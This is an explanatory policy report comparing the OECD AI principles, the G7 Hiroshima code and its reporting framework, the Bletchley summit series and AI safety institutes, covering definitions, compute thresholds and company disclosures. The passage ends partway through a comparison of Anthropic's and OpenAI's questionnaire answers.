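# Overlap and fragmentation among international AI governance instruments: the OECD principles, the Bletchley Process, the G7 code and AI safety institute disclosure

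## What are the four instruments, and what binds a developer to them?

International AI governance consists of the agreements, codes and institutions through which governments try to manage AI, which companies build in a few countries and sell in nearly every country. Most of it is recent, and most is voluntary. *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023), from the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, counted more than 50 active international initiatives. Among those that governments led outside the United Nations, it found only two that aimed at binding rules across borders: the EU AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty.

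Four instruments bear most directly on the companies that build advanced models. They are the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries; a code of conduct from the G7 group of large industrial democracies; the summits that began at Bletchley Park in England; and the government institutes that test AI models. Under all four, governments broadly want developers to assess risks, test their models and report the results. But different bodies run the instruments, and a company's response to one does not count as a response to the others.

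### Soft law

None of the four international instruments itself places a legal duty on developers. Lawyers call such norms soft law, meaning that governments or companies endorse them without being legally bound to follow them. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the voluntary codes of the G7 and similar groups. The OECD describes its own recommendations as "not legally binding" but says they represent a "political commitment", which adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. No court enforces that expectation, and no one is fined for failing to meet it.

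Such norms can still change what companies do, partly through reputation. The OECD publishes the names, logos and reports of organisations that report under the G7 code, and it can remove them from the list. Removal is a mild penalty, and it works only on a company that has joined and cares whether others notice its removal.

Procurement can bind a developer more tightly. A ministry that buys AI services can write a voluntary standard into the contract, which makes compliance a legal obligation for the supplier. Neither the OECD nor the G7 text includes such a condition, so it is up to the buyer to add one. An American example, unconnected with either instrument, shows the leverage buyers can have. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that orders an end to national security contracts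 with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Evidently, buyers can also use contracts to loosen a developer's restrictions.

The best-documented way for these instruments to bind developers is through legislation. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. The OECD is describing its own influence, but anyone can check a borrowed definition against the statute. Once legislators copy the wording into law, it is binding even if the original text was not. Voluntary codes also serve as interim guidance. Global Partners Digital pointed to the lag between passing a regulation and enforcing it, when companies have little else to go by, and the G7 governments offered their code for companies to follow while they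 worked out more lasting rules.

### The four in order of appearance

The OECD principles came first. Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019, after preparatory work by more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society. It contains five principles (on inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety, and accountability) and five recommendations for national policy. It is addressed to governments, but it also calls on all "AI actors", including companies, to apply the principles according to their roles. Countries outside the OECD may adhere too, and the OECD counts 47 adherents. G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the Recommendation a month after its adoption. The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition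 of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. That version remains current in December 2026. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee oversees the Recommendation through a working party on AI governance and must next report to the OECD Council on its implementation by 2029.

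The G7 code followed in October 2023. Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, had launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on advanced AI. The talks produced the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary list of 11 actions that builds on the OECD principles. The code is addressed to developers, whether companies, universities or public bodies, and each government may apply the actions in its own way. The G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor who follows the code, which led to the G7 reporting framework, a public questionnaire that opened in February 2025. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. On 4 May 2026, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, still counted 25 organisations in its *Hiroshima AI Process*.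 Later that month the OECD launched version 2.0, a shorter form also open to smaller firms and to companies that deploy AI without developing it. OECD (2026) reported pledges from more than 50 companies, though a pledge takes less effort than a report. Political backing also looks uneven. In March 2026 the Hiroshima Friends Group, a wider circle of supporters, adopted an action plan in Tokyo, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention the process.

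Days after the G7 code appeared, the British government brought 28 countries and the European Union together at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023. China and India, neither of them an OECD member, attended, which gave the meeting a wider reach than the G7. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and agreed to study the risks together. They asked little of developers, only encouraging "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure and contain harmful capabilities. The meeting became the first in a series, the Bletchley Process, with further summits in Seoul in May 2024, where companies made the Seoul commitments, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The host government organises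 each summit and largely sets its theme, which has changed over time. Participants at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi opened their declaration with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations adopted this nonbinding text; three more countries joined later. Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, and the United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

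The AI safety institutes grew out of the same summit. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them, whatever it is now called. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from Bletchley, records that ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on safety testing. China had joined the declaration but was not in this group. Britain set up the first institute, and other governments copied the idea. Ten countries and the EU called at Seoul for a network of such bodies, according to Onikepe's *Interoperability in AI Governance* (2024). The network dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety"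 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on running evaluations, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as support for third-party evaluators.

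### Four different kinds of thing

The OECD principles are a recommendation to governments, the Bletchley Process is a series of summits, the G7 code is a list of actions for companies, and the AI safety institutes make agreements with developers on access to models. A developer can follow the OECD principles, but only governments can formally adhere to the recommendation. It can endorse the G7 code and file a report. At a summit, it can make promises of its own, but it does not sign the governments' declaration. It negotiates its agreement with an institute, so its terms may differ from another company's.

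| Instrument | Addressee | Legal force | Reporting duty | Checking body | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments, with a call on companies and other AI actors | Nonbinding recommendation | None for companies | OECD committee reviews how governments implement them | The text, implementation reports, a database of national policies |
| G7 code (October 2023) | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Voluntary guidance | Yearly report, for those that join the G7 reporting framework | OECD staff check that a report is complete, not that it is true | Full reports on an OECD website |
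| Bletchley Process (November 2023) | Governments; companies through separate promises | Nonbinding declarations and promises | None in the Bletchley Declaration | None in the Bletchley Declaration | Declarations, chairs' statements, companies' promises |
| AI safety institutes (from 2023) | Individual developers | Mostly voluntary agreements; the EU body has regulatory powers | Depends on the agreement | The institute tests the model itself | Guidance on testing, research |

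The instruments differ most in the column on checking. For the G7 code, OECD staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that its links work, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They do not assess the substance of the answers, and a listing is not a certification. The OECD may delist an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but nobody at the OECD has the job of looking for a mismatch, so that rule will presumably matter only when a journalist, a rival or an employee finds one.

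Of the four arrangements, only the institutes can examine a model and so gather direct technical evidence about a particular product. In most countries they need the developer's consent to do so. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release; its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In June a presidential order set up another voluntary scheme, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether this scheme will connect to CAISI's evaluations or run beside them, so a developer may face two separate processes within one government. Institutes also differ in their powers, and Onikepe contrasted the British institute, which informs policy but does not regulate, with the EU's body, which has regulatory powers.

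The institutes have kept these national roles as members of the network. CAISI hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later its parent agency, the American standards body NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Some of the closer cooperation is bilateral. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that covers information on the risks of advanced models and, more tentatively, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

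### Binding law on the same ground

Legislation, unlike the four instruments, legally binds developers. The EU AI Act and laws in some US states now cover some of the same subjects as the instruments, including risk management and disclosure, and a company within their scope must comply whether or not it has endorsed any of the instruments. During 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August. By contrast, the US federal government's June order on access before release expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The voluntary instruments still matter in large part because the same model can be subject to a statute in one market and at most a voluntary commitment in another.

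### Words for joining them up

Proposals to connect the instruments rely on terms that people often use loosely, especially "interoperability". Engineers use it for separate systems that can exchange data and work together, and policymakers have borrowed it for sets of rules that can work together without becoming one. Onikepe found no agreed meaning in 2024. One definition, from the Policy Network on AI, an expert group linked to the United Nations, covers processes, the activities of the parties and their connections, and agreed ways to communicate and cooperate. That definition is broad enough to include almost any regular contact between two institutions.

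Three narrower terms are more useful. Joint implementation means running two or more instruments through one shared procedure, secretariat or calendar, so that a developer might fill in one form for all of them. Mutual recognition means that each authority accepts an assessment or filing made under the other's system as meeting its own requirement. If the Japanese and British institutes had such an arrangement, a test done for one would meet the other's requirement. Onikepe reports that an expert workshop convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested mutual recognition of certification between institutes. A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one instrument to those of another. It can save a compliance team days of work, but it has no legal effect of its own, so an authority can still reject an answer that the table marks as equivalent.

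## How much of their language comes from the OECD principles?

The four instruments seem to share a vocabulary, which would make a crosswalk between them easier to draw up, but only some of it comes from the OECD principles. The definition of an AI system does, and European legislators copied it almost word for word. The OECD had much less influence on the language about what developers are supposed to do. Most of the G7 code's actions follow a list of promises that several AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The terms that determine which models count as advanced enough to matter also come from outside the OECD. People still usually trace the shared vocabulary to the principles, and the OECD encourages this by describing the G7 reporting framework as building on them.

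### The definition of an AI system

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals set by people. It rewrote most of this definition on 8 November 2023.

| Element | 2019 wording | Wording since November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system" | Unchanged |
| Goals | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
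| Way of working | No mention of input or inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three, plus "content" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Independence and change | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varying levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

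The old phrase about human-defined objectives fitted chatbots badly, because developers train them on huge amounts of text and nobody writes down every goal the finished system will pursue. The word "infers" excludes ordinary software, such as a payroll program that only applies rules its programmers wrote. "Adaptiveness" allows for systems that keep changing after release. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" partly for "alignment with other international processes".

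The resulting definition is very broad. It contains no test of size, capability or danger, so it covers both a spam filter that learns from examples and the most capable chatbot. It also describes whole systems, and the OECD treats building a model as one phase in a system's life, whereas rules for advanced AI mostly concern the model.

The EU adopted the OECD definition late, after the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had relied on a list of programming techniques. In November 2023, CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the new OECD wording was expected to go into the EU's rules. Article 3 of the act, which became law in 2024, repeats the OECD text from "explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". The one substantive change is that the EU moved autonomy and adaptiveness, which the OECD mentions in a separate,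 descriptive sentence, into the definition itself. Under Article 3, a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness". On a strict reading, EU law therefore requires some autonomy but not adaptiveness.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, stayed closer still. Its framework convention on AI, also from 2024, keeps the OECD's two sentences and mainly changes "can influence" to "may influence". The convention had little force at first: no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, according to Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

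People may interpret the same words differently even when one text copies them from another. The EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the AI Act's definition means, and it does not have to follow the OECD's interpretation.

### The five principles

The OECD's five principles apply to every AI system in this broad sense. Under the principle on inclusive growth and well-being, developers and others should aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet. The principle on human rights and democratic values covers fairness, privacy and labour rights, and calls for safeguards such as human oversight. Transparency means explaining a system's capabilities and limitations, telling people when they are dealing with one, and giving those it harms enough information to challenge its output. Systems should be robust, secure and safe in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. Accountability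 means tracking datasets, processes and decisions, which the OECD calls traceability, and managing risks throughout a system's life.

The OECD principles set no numerical targets or deadlines, and several include qualifiers such as "appropriate to the context". This makes it easy to endorse them and difficult to show that anyone has failed to meet them.

In its 2024 revision, the OECD added language on misinformation amplified by AI, uses outside a system's intended purpose, and environmental sustainability, as well as the power to override a dangerous system. It asked companies to work with their suppliers and users on risks, and governments to make their rules work together. It also moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, so a crosswalk drawn up before May 2024 may now point to the wrong principle.

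Some of these additions had already appeared in the G7 code, which mentions disinformation, misuse after release and environmental impacts. The code may well have influenced the revised OECD principles in turn. The OECD says it revised the principles partly to reflect policy developments, though its list of changes does not mention the code.

### The White House list behind the G7 code

The G7 governments called their code a "living document" meant "to build on the existing OECD AI Principles". They published it on 30 October 2023, nine days before the OECD adopted its new definition and six months before it revised the principles, so they were building on the 2019 text. Some of the code's phrases are recognisable from that text. Under the code, developers should enable traceability of "datasets, processes, and decisions", their systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and they should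 prioritise "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI".

The practical instructions mostly have another source. In July 2023 several AI companies made eight voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to:

- attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour, and let outsiders do so (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with other companies and governments;
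- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do;
- research the risks to society;
- use AI on society's greatest challenges.

All eight reappear in the G7 code, as actions 1 to 4 and 6 to 9, often in the same words. Both texts list "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" as possible rewards for outsiders, and in both, the data attached to AI-generated content should include "an identifier of the service or model that created the content". In both, testing should cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. The G7 added threats to democratic values and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The three remaining actions,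 on governance policies, technical standards and data protection, are closer to the OECD's concerns.

The G7 code almost certainly draws on the White House commitments, although it does not credit the White House. Some of the sentences match, and the American government had announced in July that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement of support, describes the code as building on commitments like those made at the White House.

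The OECD supplied much of the G7 code's general language about values, and the White House list supplied most of the tasks. The OECD Recommendation doesn't mention testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or restricting access to its weights, so a developer could follow all five OECD principles without learning that it should do either.

### What the summit texts cite

The Bletchley declaration does not name the OECD or the G7. In it, governments resolved to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" and noted that "common principles and codes of conduct" could be relevant. Parts of the text resemble the OECD principles, such as the references to inclusive growth and sustainable development, or the list that runs from "transparency and explainability" to fairness and accountability. But these terms were common by 2023. UNESCO, the UN's cultural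 organisation, had used many of them in its recommendation on AI ethics, which Golpayegani and colleagues describe as a commitment by 193 countries. The resemblance therefore cannot show which text the drafters drew on.

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU "welcome the recently updated OECD AI principles" and support putting the G7 code into practice. Singapore is the only one of the ten countries outside the OECD. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, adopted a longer statement that mentions neither the principles nor the code. OECD members presumably find it easier to agree on a reference to the OECD, but the ministers gave no reason for leaving it out.

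The companies did not mention the OECD in their Seoul commitments either. The text, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a paragraph of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House commitments in the same order and largely in the same words. A UK government press release on the Seoul commitments listed the American commitments and the G7 code among other "existing commitments". The most specific language that the G7 code and the Seoul commitments share therefore comes from the White House list. The more demanding half of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, has no precedent in either the White House list or the OECD principles.

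### Shared words, different commitments

The word "trustworthy" appears in all these texts but can mean different things. The OECD uses "trustworthy AI" for its whole goal, which it describes in five principles that include safety and security. The White House made safety, security and trust three separate headings, and put watermarks, public reporting and research on bias under trust. The G7's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" uses the same three categories. A company's report on its "trustworthy AI" work may therefore cover everything the company does about risk, or only one of those categories.

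Golpayegani and colleagues studied such vocabulary across 13 documents that international bodies published between January 2018 and August 2025. Eight came from EU bodies and the rest from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher read six of the documents and labelled their concepts by hand. The team then ran a topic model, which groups related sentences, on each of the 13 documents, and two members named the groups.

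The hand-labelling produced 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents. The topic model yielded 100 topics in the EU texts and 58 in the others, with 26 in common. The OECD, G20 and UN documents overlapped on many topics, as expected for the G20, whose principles came from the OECD's. The UNESCO and Council of Europe documents differed from them, for example by giving more attention to vulnerable groups. The EU's language moved over time from ethics towards compliance and enforcement.

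The researchers conclude from this that institutions agree on terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" but attach different values to them. They argue that this pattern of "same terminology, different values" undermines mutual recognition. This is their interpretation, because the counts show which concepts occur but not what each institution means by them. The corpus also leaves out the G7 code and every summit text, and the article is inconsistent about the sixth hand-labelled document, naming a UN report in one place and the Council of Europe convention in another. The conclusion is still plausible. The two uses of "trustworthy" in the OECD and White House texts are a clear example from outside the corpus.

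Agreement declines further when governments turn principles into rules. Digital Policy Alert, a project that tracks digital regulation, compared eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions in 2024 and sorted their requirements under the OECD principles. Of the 74 kinds of requirement it found, only three appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in just one or two. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, were more positive about the G7 members, finding "a high degree of interoperability" between their national frameworks and the code. The two findings are compatible, because rules with similar aims can impose different requirements. Habuka and Socol de la Osa still want the G7 to develop a common vocabulary.

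### Which models count

The OECD definition was too broad to set the scope of any of the instruments for advanced AI, because it would have included every spam filter. Their drafters chose narrower terms, which differ from one instrument to another.

| Text | Term | What makes a model count | Numerical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code | Advanced AI systems | Being among "the most advanced AI systems" | None |
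| Bletchley Declaration | Frontier AI | Capabilities that match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models" | None |
| Seoul commitments | Frontier AI | Capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced models" | None |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | "High-impact capabilities", or a decision by the European Commission | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
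| California's SB 53 | Frontier model | A "foundation model" above the numerical line | More than 10²⁶ training operations |

The numbers refer to training compute, the total arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Californian figure is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, ten times the European one.

The G7 definition is close to circular because it defines an advanced AI system as one of the most advanced AI systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the drafters probably left it loose so that the code could adapt as the technology changed. The earlier White House commitments were more exact but quickly became dated. They applied only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

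The summits' "frontier" also moves with the technology. At Bletchley the governments included some narrow AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which may arise in fields such as biotechnology, while the companies at Seoul included only general-purpose systems. The AI Act uses different terminology, but it defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same words as Bletchley, as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. One group of drafters may have borrowed from the other. The EU also added a numerical threshold, which a company can check before anyone has compared its model with its rivals'.

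California relies on the number alone to separate frontier models from other foundation models. Its governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. In the findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or "behind the frontier", may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

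### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose a company finishes a general-purpose language model in December 2026, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

Once the company builds the model into a chatbot, the chatbot is an AI system under the OECD definition and the versions of it in the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, regardless of the amount of compute. The OECD principles also apply to the company.

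Under the G7 code, the company has to judge for itself whether its system is among the most advanced. If its rivals sell much better models, it can reasonably decide that its own is not. The answer makes little difference, because under version 2.0 of the reporting framework the company can choose whether to report in either case.

Whether the model qualifies under the Bletchley Declaration depends on what "today" means. If it means November 2023, the model almost certainly qualifies, because developers have since learned to get far more out of the same compute. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the model has to match the best models of December 2026. The Seoul definition raises the same problem, but only for a company that has made the commitments. Read literally, "match or exceed" covers the leading model and its equals but not the runner-up, which can hardly be what the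 governments and companies intended.

In the EU, the company has crossed the 10²⁵ threshold and must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to make that case itself. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Under California's statute, the same model is not a frontier model. The statute counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run, and the company would have to more than double that total to cross the threshold. If the company has trained another, larger model, it is already a "frontier developer", but the duties for releasing a frontier model would still not apply to this one.

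This gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations matters for some of the best-known models. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. The count includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic did not say which models used fewer than 10²⁶, and some used considerably less compute than others, so the disclosure does not show how many fall between the two thresholds.

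Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much recent progress has come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. California would then have the same threshold as the EU, and the model in the example would fall under both laws. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Outsiders can do little to check that belief, or to tell whether a given model exceeds either threshold, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret.

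## What does the G7 code ask, and what do companies report under it?

Several leading developers disclose little about their training compute but publish reports under the G7 code on how they manage risk. By 30 November 2026 the OECD had posted 60 of these reports, from about 44 organisations. The companies write the reports themselves, so the reports are much better evidence of what companies will claim in public than of what they do.

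### The 11 actions

The G7 code's 11 actions overlap, so it helps to sort them by what a developer would have to produce.

| What the developer produces | Actions | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and fixes | 1, 2 | Identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life; dealing with weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release |
| Public documents | 3, 5 | Reports on what each significant release can and cannot do; policies on governance, risk and privacy |
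| Information for others | 4 | Sharing information on risks and incidents with companies, governments, civil society and researchers |
| Technical safeguards | 6, 7, 11 | Physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders; watermarks or similar labels where feasible; protection of personal data and intellectual property |
| Research, projects and standards | 8, 9, 10 | Research on reducing risks; AI projects on climate, health and education; work on international technical standards |

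Action 1 applies throughout a system's life but focuses on the period before release, while action 2 covers problems that appear only once people are using the system.

Under action 3, the most concrete, the developer should publish a report for each significant release with the results of its safety evaluations and red-teaming, the system's main limitations, and its effects on matters such as bias and privacy. Under action 5, it should also publish its governance and risk policies and explain how it applies them. Action 4 covers information that a developer may not want to publish in full but that other companies or governments could use, such as evidence of a new kind of attack. The code sets no deadline for reporting an incident and does not define how serious an incident has to be to be reported.

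Outsiders can check some of these actions much more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company published a report with its latest model. It is harder to judge whether the company prioritizes safety research, as action 8 requires, because the code sets no minimum budget or number of staff. Action 9 is even looser, since almost any company with a health project could claim to follow it.

### From the code to a questionnaire

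The code has no reporting procedure of its own. In their Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 governments promised to develop one, and the OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and examines the first year of reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Most of the team worked at the Brookings Institution or the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American research organisations.

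Version 1 of the questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions, nearly all open-ended. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, but most have follow-ups, so it may not be much quicker for a company to complete. Both versions use the same seven themes.

| Theme | Actions | Example of a topic in version 2.0 |
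|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Isolation of systems during testing |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Which test results the organisation publishes |
| Organisational governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether the board oversees AI risk |
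| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | Areas of safety research |
| Human and global interests | 9 | Training that helps the public understand AI |

The seven themes do not match the actions neatly. To find out how a company shares information about incidents, which falls under action 4, a reader has to look through four themes.

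### How an organisation files a report

An organisation can file a report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that now works jointly with the OECD), or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD principles.

In version 2.0, the organisation first ticks one or more roles. A model developer designs and trains models, an application developer builds them into products or services, and a deployer puts those applications to use. Symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. For example, the question about training data sources is for model developers, while the question about how organisations classify risks is for all three roles.

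Many questions combine tick boxes with free text. For testing, the organisation selects methods from a list that includes internal red-teaming, red-teaming by independent outsiders, public benchmarks and incident reports. It also answers yes or no on whether any national AI safety institute took part. It then describes in its own words who has the authority to release a system, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place.

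The question on thresholds for unreasonable risk takes only free text, and an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its general decision process instead. This makes sense for a small firm that builds on someone else's model, but it also lets a leading developer complete the form without naming a threshold.

The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which are systems that can plan, use tools and act with some independence. Organisations that build or use agents tick the controls they apply, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of the agent's actions. They can also tick "Not currently implemented".

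Finally, the organisation confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and submits the form online. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the work takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can gather the information. The OECD publishes every report in full, so companies must leave out anything confidential. They must file again at least every 12 months, and the OECD may request further answers in between.

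### Checking and delisting

Before publication, the OECD checks reports for eligibility, completeness and working links, but otherwise "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" their content. It may ask for supporting information that it will not publish, but its rules do not require it to.

Under the OECD's rules, an organisation may lose its listing on any of four grounds:

- it turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
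- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for further answers;
- its conduct does not match its report, or it knowingly gave inaccurate information.

The word "may" leaves the decision to the OECD in every case. The rules also give outsiders no procedure for flagging a mismatch between a company's conduct and its report.

Such a mismatch would be easier to discover for some claims than for others. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company publishes a model or system card, or an addendum to one, with each model release. Anyone can look for these documents, which describe a model's abilities and test results. The report also states that all staff receive security and privacy training, which outsiders cannot confirm. Employees would know if this were untrue, and a government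 institute or regulator might find out, but the G7 reporting framework does not require any of them to tell the OECD.

The OECD's list shows no sign that it has removed any organisation. All 25 organisations that filed in 2025 were still there on 30 November 2026, as were all 31 reports that the OECD counted between June and September 2026. A missed renewal is the easiest breach to detect, because it only requires checking dates. Nine of the 25 had reports more than a year old and had not filed again: ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake.

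This suggests but does not prove that the OECD ignores its own rule. Delisting applies to a page of participants' names and logos, so an organisation could be delisted while its old report stayed online. The OECD may also have allowed extra time because version 2.0 opened only in late May 2026, more than 13 months after most of the early reports.

### The reports of 2025

Nine of the 25 reports from 2025 came from Japan, which launched the process, and seven came from the United States. None came from Britain, France or Italy, which are also G7 members.

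The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed the 20 reports available when it was published in September 2025. (The OECD now describes all 25 reports as analysed there, but five appeared later.) According to the OECD (2025), many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Nobody had verified the reports, so part of this difference may be because large firms have more people to write about their practices.

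In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, an article for the legal news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the 20 reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the form's loose structure. Hersey also wrote that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Many organisations described red-teaming, but they rarely gave error rates or benchmark results that would show how well their safeguards worked. Most did not clearly distinguish current practices from planned ones.

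The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length had little to do with the importance of the company. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28, Anthropic's at 10, and that of Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, at 9. Bogen and colleagues found that some developers of the largest models answered in less detail than smaller organisations did, because these developers could point to documents they had already published.

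### One question, two answers

In version 1 of its questionnaire, the OECD asked companies to describe how they test whether a system is fit to move beyond development, for example through red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their answers on 15 April 2025.

Anthropic answered in one sentence, referring readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on its website. It gave no details of its testing in the report.

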